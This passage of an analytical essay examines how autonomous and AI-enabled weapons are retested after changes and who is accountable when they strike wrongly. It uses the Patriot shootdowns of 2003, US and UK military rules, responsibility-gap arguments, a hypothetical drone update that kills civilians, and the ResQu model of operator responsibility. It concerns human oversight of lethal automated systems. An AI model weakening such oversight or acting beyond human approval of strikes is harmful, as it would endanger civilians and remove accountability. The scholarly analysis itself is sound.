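| Updated software or retrained network | Results from the old version | All earlier tests of critical functions, plus tests of the new behaviour |
| New radio or computer | Measured delays | Timing and lost-link tests |
| New region, season or type of target | Recognition results | Field trials in those conditions |
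| New jammer or decoy | Assumptions about the enemy | Trials against a team that uses it |
| More drones for each operator | Reaction times | Handover and workload tests |
| End of human approval for each strike | Reliance on a person to catch errors | Nearly everything |
| Accident or near miss | The claim itself | Tests of whatever the investigation finds |

Most of these changes do not alter the code, so a rule that required rechecks only after software updates would miss them. Regular rechecks, perhaps every year on a fixed date, would help catch slow changes that nobody reported.

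An assurance case can also mislead the people who prepare it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that a competent one would have prevented the disaster. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they collected evidence to support that assumption. A project under pressure to deliver could easily do the same.

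Outside auditors are the obvious remedy, but they may disagree about whether an assurance case is acceptable. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, reports that stakeholders saw a problem in finding objective criteria for acceptability, which would ideally lead different auditors to the same result every time. Auditors also need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. Companies might want to hide the inner part of an assurance case to protect their intellectual property, and an auditor would then be judging the conclusion without seeing the argument for it.

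### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The investigations found causes that arose well before the crews' shifts began, whereas Boulanin and colleagues blamed the operators' poor grasp of the situation.

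In 2004, the Ministry of Defence published the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado. The board first examined why the battery's computer had misclassified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the board thought they should have matched the threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure on board.

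The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats more than recognising false alarms. They also could not easily check the computer's classification, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

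The crew decided to launch, so an abort button would have changed nothing. They controlled the weapon but had no good reason to doubt what it displayed. The battery would have passed a test that measured only whether it obeyed its operators.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reconstructed the F/A-18 case in his book *Army of None* (2018). The system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, apparently to prepare for a shot. But the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire at once. Testing every control in every state should reveal this kind of fault, where a control that is harmless in one mode is lethal in another.

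A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were nine missile attacks and 41,000 coalition flights. If every flight had passed a Patriot battery and the software had mistaken only 0.1 per cent of them for missiles, it would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. More than four in five alarms would have concerned friendly aircraft, even with an error rate that would look excellent in a test report.

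The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. These exercises had exposed the problem, but no one was required to act on the results. Requiring a recheck is of little use unless somebody also has the power to keep the weapon out of service until it passes.

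### What military rules require in late 2026

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get input from the operator. After changes to a weapon, developers must repeat earlier tests to check that critical safety features still work. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for official reviews but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

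An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This covers most of the changes that would undermine the drone's test record. The weak point is the word "substantially", because twenty small retrainings could together produce a very different weapon without any one of them requiring a review. Supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review but still need testing. A modern counterpart of the 2003 Patriot batteries would probably be exempt.

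Later guidance covers testing in more detail. A Pentagon manual of December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook of February 2025 covers testing during development. In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended around September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

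Other US policies are already changing what tests have to prove. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. A commander could therefore turn one into an autonomous weapon without changing its code, and test results that depended on a person catching the software's mistakes would no longer apply.

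The Pentagon also wants to buy such systems faster. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's new programme for autonomous warfare, wrote in October 2026 that the choice of which systems to expand would depend on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Combat is a realistic test, but weapons succeed in it mainly by hitting their targets, so a drone that destroys 50 vehicles will look successful even if nobody ever tried to call it back.

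MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that rules in effect since 8 September 2026 require people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Without these records, nobody could tell which version a set of test results belongs to.

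Britain's JSP 936 is more explicit about AI. Developers must define the conditions a system is designed for (its operational design domain) and test it across that domain, including at the edges. They must also show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour. Users must monitor the system's performance and surroundings "at an appropriate rate". JSP 936 forbids using AI where the risk of being unable to assure the system is too high. It leaves the monitoring rate and the acceptable risk to each project, which is reasonable for rules that cover both payroll software and missiles but gives auditors few fixed standards to check a project against.

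In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the rulebook as in many ways an "aiming point" and allows teams that cannot yet comply to plan a route to compliance. The ministry promised to review the document at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, a change that would make the tests more important.

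Britain is piloting the AI Model Arena, which CSIS describes as a facility that tests models in realistic missions and under adversarial conditions. The arena is not yet permanent, and there is no defined process for using its results in checks after a system enters service. The duties to monitor performance and reassess modified models have not become concrete contract terms either. A supplier could therefore deliver a model that passed every test in the arena and have no contractual duty to help if its performance later declines.

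## What it means for a person to be accountable

Somebody has to order a retest, read the results and decide whether the weapon goes back into service. Whoever makes that decision has to answer for it, and for any decision to skip the test. Armed forces can easily name such a person, but it is harder to make sure that the person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly held accountable.

### Koch's "somebody"

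Koch asks who bears responsibility, for whom, and before whom. In his view, the people who research, develop and certify a weapon bear it, as well as those who prepare and carry out the mission. Their relationship with the people they are responsible for concerns the future, and consists of care on one side and trust on the other. They also have to justify to an authority what has already happened. Koch adds that liability for damage is not enough, especially in military operations. He also expects people to be willing to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other.

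The people who are owed care are usually not the ones who receive an explanation. An engineer who certifies a drone owes care to villagers who will never learn the engineer's name, but reports to a ministry. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people a role exists to protect have standing to demand an answer themselves, even when nobody can reconstruct what the software did. In its example, an AI agent manages an academic's e-mail, and a student it has neglected can go to the academic and ask for an explanation. The villagers can't go to the engineer, so a court or commission would have to ask on their behalf.

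Koch's demand that a "distinct 'somebody'" always be responsible is ambiguous. It could mean that one person answers for everything a weapon does, or that each important decision has its own responsible person. His long list of people suggests the second reading, but a ministry could satisfy his wording with the first. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defend something close to the first. They propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts in advance for whatever the weapon does. Bereaved families would then know who was responsible, and a general who had accepted responsibility would have a strong reason to insist on good tests. But accepting responsibility does not give the general control over the weapon, and the general may have retired by the time it fails.

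### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when a negligent collision occurs. Saying that she is responsible can mean four different things.

- Role responsibility consists of the duties that an organisation assigns in advance. The captain has them at every hour, awake or asleep.
- Causal responsibility is the share that a person's own decisions had in the outcome. Hers was probably small that night, though she may have chosen and trained the watch. Researchers have tried to put a number on this share.
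- Moral responsibility concerns whether blame is fair. That depends on how well she prepared her crew.
- Legal responsibility concerns what a court or other authority may impose. The navy can remove her from command without any court convicting her of a crime.

Filler describes command responsibility under US Navy rules as absolute, but adds that leaders lose their posts for failing to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure.

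Having to answer for a decision is also different from deserving blame. Baum and colleagues explain that a person who must answer may offer a justification, which shows that the decision was right, or an excuse, which admits that it was wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. The person can fairly be blamed only if both fail.

Traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data, software version and human decisions led to an outcome, does not by itself make a person accountable. Suppose a log shows that Lieutenant Weber confirmed a strike at 14:03. It may not show that Weber had four seconds to look, that the screen hid the system's second-best guess, or that refusing required a colonel's permission. The log would be accurate even though Weber had no real choice. Filler treats traceability as a forensic record and accountability as a moral and legal condition. He does think AI can improve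 matters, because software can record which information it processed and which options it rejected, while a tired officer's reasoning leaves no such record.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible, although it seems that somebody should be. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument for learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Put together, it runs as follows:

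1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could know the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could control or foresee.
3. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. So some of the harm that such machines do has no responsible author.
5. A way of fighting is just only if somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
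6. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Matthias accepts the first four steps but thinks that society cannot do without learning machines. Sparrow takes all six.

To support the first premise, Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody would blame the technician. Normally, a machine's operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so users who follow it take over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

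The second premise rests on how engineers build learning systems. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct any error, but nobody can read the knowledge in a neural network in the same way. A system that keeps learning during use also has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias describes an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted.

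But an army can prohibit machine learning in the field and load new versions of a weapon's software only after somebody has approved them. Each change then has an author, an approver and a date. The makers still cannot predict every output, but they can decide whether to release the software, so they have much more control than the lift's manufacturer.

The third premise is the least disputed. Sparrow argues that responsibility makes sense only for something we could punish, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no existing weapon has. Koch reaches the same conclusion by calling every machine a "something".

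Sparrow's example is more exotic than the weapons Koch writes about. A drone with its own reasons deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to bear responsibility themselves. A drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher has no such reasons. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that its users cannot always predict it, Sparrow accepts that it may be similar enough to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. By Sparrow's own reasoning, then, software that merely makes mistakes hardly creates a responsibility gap.

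Sparrow defends the fifth premise by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons for which typically no one is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a Cambridge handbook chapter, argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. That seems reasonable for lifts but less convincing for weapons, because the people they kill by mistake usually get none of the benefits and had no say in the decision to use them.

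### Three replies

The most common reply to the gap argument is that commanders are accountable for deploying a weapon they cannot fully predict. Suppose tests show that a drone picks a wrong target in 2 per cent of strikes, and a commander orders 50 strikes. The chance of at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The commander cannot know which strike will go wrong, but decides whether to take the risk. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not rule out errors. But artillery officers also have only statistics like these, and we usually still think someone is responsible for where the shells land.

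Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, supports this reply with the case of Steven Green, a US soldier who raped and murdered a 14-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her family. Before the murders, Green had told a mental-health team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green's superiors morally responsible for leaving him on duty, without reducing Green's own blame. He thinks commanders would be similarly responsible for weapons unfit to discriminate between targets.

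The case supports blaming commanders who ignore warnings well enough, but it helps less with a weapon that has a clean record, because Green's superiors had plenty of evidence. The reply also works only for the risk the commander accepted. If an update has raised the error rate from 2 to 10 per cent and nobody has told the commander, the villagers faced a higher risk than the commander had accepted.

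Others reply that people can share responsibility, and Schieman argues that in war they always do. Baum and colleagues add that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's, so a supplier and a user can both be fully answerable for the same harm. This addresses the worry that each person in a long chain bears only a little responsibility, but not the case where each person's error was too small to deserve blame and the errors together caused the harm.

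Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the notion of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign. Either the harm was an accident, or somebody is indirectly to blame, like a driver who got drunk before losing control of the car. They also object to asking what we would say if a human had done the same thing, because a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody expects to blame.

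This defeats one definition of the gap, but Sparrow needs only the claim that we should not build weapons whose killings nobody has to answer for. That claim would remain true even if no blame were fitting. The paper's alternative definition is more useful. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a control gap as a shortfall between the control an agent has and the control it morally ought to have, or at least to imitate. Such a shortfall exposes others to unacceptable risk. The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close the gap, and if they neglect that duty, they are indirectly to blame for the harm.

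Engineers can look for a gap of this kind before anyone gets hurt, which makes it a better basis for Koch's analysis than a debate about blame after the fact. It also suggests that learning software is seldom the whole cause when nobody seems responsible. Often the organisation could have given somebody the knowledge or the power to prevent the harm, but did not.

### What the law covers

Most attacks that kill civilians by mistake are not war crimes. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor normally has to prove intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, this means proving that the accused meant to cause it or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. An operator who mistakes a bus for a launcher meets neither condition. A commander who knows of a 2 per cent error rate probably doesn't either, because an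 error in one strike out of 50 is not the ordinary course of events.

Naming an accountable person does not mean that a court will convict anyone. In September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The strike killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. Everybody knew that Klein had given the order, and no machine learning was involved, but German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because he had believed that only insurgents were at the tankers.

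Command responsibility, in Article 28 of the Statute, covers commanders who did not order a crime. They are guilty if forces under their effective control commit crimes, they knew or should have known about them, and they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The first condition is a problem for military AI because software cannot form criminal intent. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the commander could be responsible.

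The second condition is also difficult. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for autonomous cyber weapons and cites the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić. Appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that negligence was not enough to convict a commander, who must have had information that put him on notice. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard sets a lower bar. But Malik and colleagues caution that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs.

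This is mainly a problem with the first incident. Once a commander has received a report of a wrong strike, they will find it much harder to plead ignorance about the next. A force that doesn't investigate its mistakes therefore makes its commanders harder to prosecute, which creates a perverse incentive not to investigate.

State responsibility is separate from personal accountability. International law attributes an army's conduct to its state, regardless of which person or machine carried out an attack. The state must still have committed a breach, such as failing to take the feasible precautions that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime.

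Compensation would matter greatly to victims. After Kunduz, Germany made voluntary payments to families, but its highest civil court rejected a claim for damages in 2016. Yet a state that pays is not a "somebody" in Koch's sense. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of human command for such systems. Each country must still work out who has to do what.

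### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This is usually the operator, who was closest to the system when it failed. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

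In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's own emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

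Vasquez was only partly a scapegoat, because she had been looking at a phone and could have watched the road. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had relied on one person to do it. One can think both that she deserved some blame and that far too little went to anyone else.

Filler sees the same danger in military command. Fast systems may turn people into "liability-bearing bottlenecks", while senior leaders claim that they lacked knowledge or control. He insists that commanders take responsibility for their decisions, including the limits they set in advance. This moves blame up the chain of command, which is an improvement, but a commander can also be a crumple zone if the company hid a defect.

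Trying to avoid a responsibility gap can produce the opposite mistake, a crumple zone. A ministry that worries about having nobody to blame can simply declare the operator responsible. This would meet Koch's demand for a "somebody" even if the operator had too little time to stop an attack, such as 12 seconds when 13 were needed.

### A wrong strike after an update

Suppose a developer retrains a drone's recognition software to find a new missile launcher, updating it from version 4.2 to version 4.3. The developer tests both versions on the same 2,000 images, and accuracy rises from 94 to 96 per cent. But 20 of the images show civilian water tankers, and the new version mistakes three of them for launchers, although the old version got all 20 right.

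An engineer mentions this in an annex to the test report. It could be bad luck, because with so few images the true error rate for tankers could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent, but nobody collects more images. The certifier reads the summary, sees the better accuracy and classifies the update as minor, so it needs no field trial. The commander receives a note promising "improved launcher recognition". The commander knows that water tankers have been supplying the local villages since a pipeline broke.

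Two days later the operator's screen shows a blurred vehicle, labelled as a launcher with 96 per cent certainty. The operator, who trained on version 4.2, has ten seconds to decide and confirms. The drone destroys a water tanker and kills three people.

| Person | Knew | Could have found out | Could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Three of 20 tankers looked like launchers to the software | The true error rate, with more images | Delay the release or warn users |
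| Certifier | Overall accuracy had improved | The errors listed in the annex | Demand a field trial |
| Commander | Water tankers were using the roads | What else the update had changed | Keep version 4.2 or require a second sensor |
| Operator | The label and the certainty | Very little in ten seconds | Refuse, but with no particular reason to |

The developer knew that the software confused tankers with launchers, and the commander knew that there were tankers in the area, but neither knew what the other knew. The software's error was dangerous only because tankers were present, and nobody had the job of connecting the two facts.

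The developer probably deserves the most blame, for disclosing a possible danger to civilians only in an annex. The note to users served as the manual in Matthias's sense, and because it omitted the new behaviour, control of that behaviour did not pass to the commander. The certifier had the power to stop the update and a duty to read the whole report. The commander has to answer for the strike but has a fair excuse, unless earlier notes had omitted similar problems. The operator has the best excuse of the four, even though the log shows the operator's name next to "confirmed".

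None of them intended to kill civilians, so they are unlikely to be convicted of a war crime. Domestic negligence law might cover the developer or the certifier. The state might be responsible for a breach if checking the annex counts as a feasible precaution.

Small changes to the story would change who is to blame. If the note had warned about tankers and the commander had loaded version 4.3 anyway, the commander would bear most of the blame. Sparrow makes the same point about any limitation that a manufacturer discloses. If the image had clearly shown people queuing with buckets, the operator would be to blame. If version 4.3 had correctly identified 500 tankers in tests and failed only because of a freak reflection, perhaps nobody would be. Even then, Baum and colleagues would require an answer from the people whose role was to guard against such harm, because those people had the opportunity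 to take precautions. They call this strict answerability. It would give relatives an answer, though many would want more.

### Drawing up an accountability map

An accountability map records, before a weapon enters service, who takes each decision that can change what it does. Names alone are not enough, for the reasons the operator's case shows. The map also has to state what each person must know first, what they can refuse, and who will question them afterwards. For the update, it might have looked like this:

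| Decision | Person | Must receive first | Can refuse by | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a version | Developer's chief engineer | Error rates for each type of civilian vehicle | Delaying the release | Procurement agency |
| Classify an update as minor | Certifier | The full test report with annexes | Ordering field trials | Head of the certification body |
| Load it for a mission | Commander | Known errors, compared with local traffic | Keeping the old version | Superior officer |
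| Confirm a strike | Operator | A warning about tankers and a second image | Withholding approval without penalty | Commander |

Baum and colleagues similarly match types of failure to the people who must answer for them. The user answers if the instructions were poor or nobody reviewed the results, and the supplier answers if the software did not follow sound instructions. Their scheme covers one user and one supplier, and they leave more complicated arrangements for later work. A scheme for a weapon would have to cover at least the four people above.

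A project can test its map by imagining a failure and asking whether each person would have had a reason to refuse and the power to do so. If the operator would have lacked either, the project has found a crumple zone before anyone has died. It can then give the operator more time and information, or assign the decision to someone else.

The map establishes only role responsibility. Investigators would still need unaltered records to establish what people knew and did. Officers change posts every few years, so the map should give names with dates as well as job titles. The developer's engineers are harder to hold accountable because they are outside the chain of command. A contract would have to require the company to name a responsible engineer and make that person available to an inquiry, even years later.

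People may also look after only their own row. In the example, the missing task lay between two rows, and a map that described only the existing jobs would have left it out. Someone on the commander's staff should have had the job of checking the list of vehicles that the software confuses against the vehicles that use the local roads.

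## Measuring how much the responsible person decides

An accountability map can identify the operator who confirms each strike without showing whether the confirmation changes the outcome. If the operator approves everything the software proposes, the weapon would hit the same targets without an operator. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility as a share between 0 and 1. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they applied it to a weapon that finds and classifies objects but leaves the final decision to attack them to a person.

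### The ResQu model

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is zero when an outcome is certain and rises as it becomes harder to guess. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event with a 95 per cent chance of happening has only 0.29 bits, because anyone who bet on it would rarely lose. For an event with probability p, the formula is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

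Let Y be the machine's classification of an object ("target" or "not a target") and Z whether the weapon engages it. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will engage an object when we know nothing about the object. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's label. Since the person makes the final decision, this remaining uncertainty can only come from them. The share is 0 if the label always determines whether the weapon engages, and 1 if knowing the label doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

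Suppose the machine labels 30 per cent of objects as targets. A compliant operator engages 95 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, so the weapon engages 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 29.9 per cent of all objects. H(Z) is therefore 0.880 bits. Once we know the label, 0.286 bits of uncertainty remain for objects labelled as targets and 0.141 bits for the others. The weighted average, H(Z|Y), is 0.3 × 0.286 + 0.7 × 0.141, or about 0.185 bits. The operator's share is 0.185 / 0.880, or about 0.21.

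A sceptical operator, who engages 70 per cent of the labelled targets and 10 per cent of the rest, has a much larger share:

| | Compliant operator | Sceptical operator |
|---|---|---|
| Engages objects labelled as targets | 95% | 70% |
| Engages other objects | 2% | 10% |
| Overrules the machine, per 100 objects | 2.9 times | 16 times |
| Uncertainty without the label | 0.880 bits | 0.855 bits |
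| Uncertainty with the label | 0.185 bits | 0.593 bits |
| Share | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The share is more useful for comparing designs or crews than as an absolute quantity. A share of 0.21 does not mean that the operator made 21 per cent of the decisions. The compliant operator overruled the machine on only about 3 objects in 100.

### What happens as machines improve

Predicting the share before anyone has used a weapon requires knowing how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability by detection sensitivity, or d′, the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target on the scale the detector observes. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a d′ of 1 recognises 69 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 31 per cent of other objects. With a d′ of 2.3, these figures are 87 and 13 per cent.

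A rational operator gives more weight to the better source of information. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and the machine is set to weigh mistakes as the person does, the person's share of the decision falls below 20 per cent. At more than three times, it is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the person's share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change a first impression.

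The person who approves each strike could therefore lose most of their influence through software updates alone, even if the rule requiring approval stayed the same. An army could restore the person's share by installing worse software, so a high share can't be a goal in itself.

The person's share also rises when the person and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Douer and Meyer calculated this for a machine with three times the person's sensitivity. The share was under 10 per cent when the two used similar thresholds, but 40 to 50 per cent when one threshold was more than ten times the other. A commander who cares far more about civilian deaths than the designers did should often overrule the machine, even if it recognises targets much better. This is probably a stronger reason to keep a person in the system than any hope that people will detect targets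 better than sensors.

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs can have the same score, because both can give the operator the same information and the final decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference is not always as large as people think. But this result depends on leaving time out of the model, and a slow response is far more dangerous when the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it.

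### Influence without judgement

The share measures how much the operator influences the outcome, but not whether the operator has any judgement. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin for every object would score 1, the highest possible share. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because the label would still predict every engagement perfectly. So would an operator who examined each object and correctly found the machine right every time, and one who approved every recommendation without looking. A low share is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone was careless.

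A project could tell these people apart by planting errors in an exercise, for example 50 schools labelled as barracks among 500 correctly labelled targets. A conscientious operator would reject most of the schools and few of the real targets. The coin-tosser would reject about half of each, and the person who approves everything would reject none.

The formula also counts other people's earlier decisions as the machine's. If an analyst entered a wrong address in a database and the software passed it on, the error is part of Y. A low score shows that the operator had little influence, but another person may have had a great deal.

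Douer and Meyer call the model an initial step and state most of its other limits. It assumes stationarity, meaning that the frequencies do not change over time, but a retrained network or a tired crew would change them. Their weapon example also assumes a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. This operator has independent information, such as a camera image when the machine uses radar, but real operators often see only what the machine shows them.

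The original model can't score a single strike, because entropy describes a pattern over many decisions. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) proposed two further measures for single events in which the person chose the action. One estimates how much the person's own observations shaped their view of the situation. It is 0 if those observations added nothing to the machine's information, 1 if the machine's information added nothing, and 0.5 if each source alone would have led to the same view.

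The other measure captures how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It equals e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of the chosen action and U* is that of the best available one. The best action scores 1. If holding fire was worth 2 units more than engaging, an operator who engaged would score e^(−2), or about 0.14. This partly answers the coin-toss objection, because a coin toss that selects a bad option gets a low score. But the score depends on the scale someone chooses for the values. If an investigator doubled all the values, the same decision would score e^(−4), or about 0.02. An inquiry could use the formula to make its assumptions explicit, but should not treat the result as an objective measurement. The measure still doesn't account for time pressure, so an operator who had four seconds gets the same score as one who had an hour.

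### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of students in Tel Aviv. The students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while a red or green signal showed a machine's verdict. In the first experiment, each of 60 students worked with both a weak machine (a d′ of 1) and a strong one (2.3). The researchers made the rectangles hard to tell apart for half of the students and easier for the rest, so the first group's ability matched the weak machine's and the second group's matched the strong machine's.

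In the second experiment, 30 students with weak ability used two strong machines. One had a threshold that suited the students' incentives, and the other flagged far more products as defective.

| Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
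| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, different threshold | 73% | 85% |

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages, but the prediction was off by more than 30 percentage points in both tests of a weak person with a strong, matching machine. This combination matters most if military software keeps improving. The students overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. Together with the machine they achieved a sensitivity of 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow its signal every time.

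After working with each machine, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the weak students gave themselves 4.3 with the weak machine and 2.5 with the strong one. Across the six conditions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. If soldiers can judge their own contribution as accurately, an anonymous questionnaire could be an easy way to find consoles where the operator contributes little to decisions. But the students had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle and learned at once whether they had been right, and operators in combat may have neither advantage.

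Other people may judge an operator's responsibility very differently. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and needs flushing with detergent. The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full tank costs 5,040. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share of responsibility zero.

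The researchers then told five employees about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker judged similarly. Five people are far too few for a general conclusion, but their answers fit the idea of the moral crumple zone.

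The supervisor had a point, however, having filled the tank half an hour earlier, so a quick call could have saved the milk. The calculation covered only two options, flushing the tank or climbing up to inspect it. Its result also depends on how much a mistake costs. If flushing a full tank had cost more than about 333,000 shekels, the operator should have inspected every tank that seemed full. Since a wrong strike kills people, an operator's best share in a weapon's decisions may be well above zero even if the software is very accurate.

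### Automation bias

The students trusted a good machine too little. Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people follow a machine even when they have reason to doubt it. Two experiments published in 2024 tested for it in military tasks, although the participants were mostly civilians.

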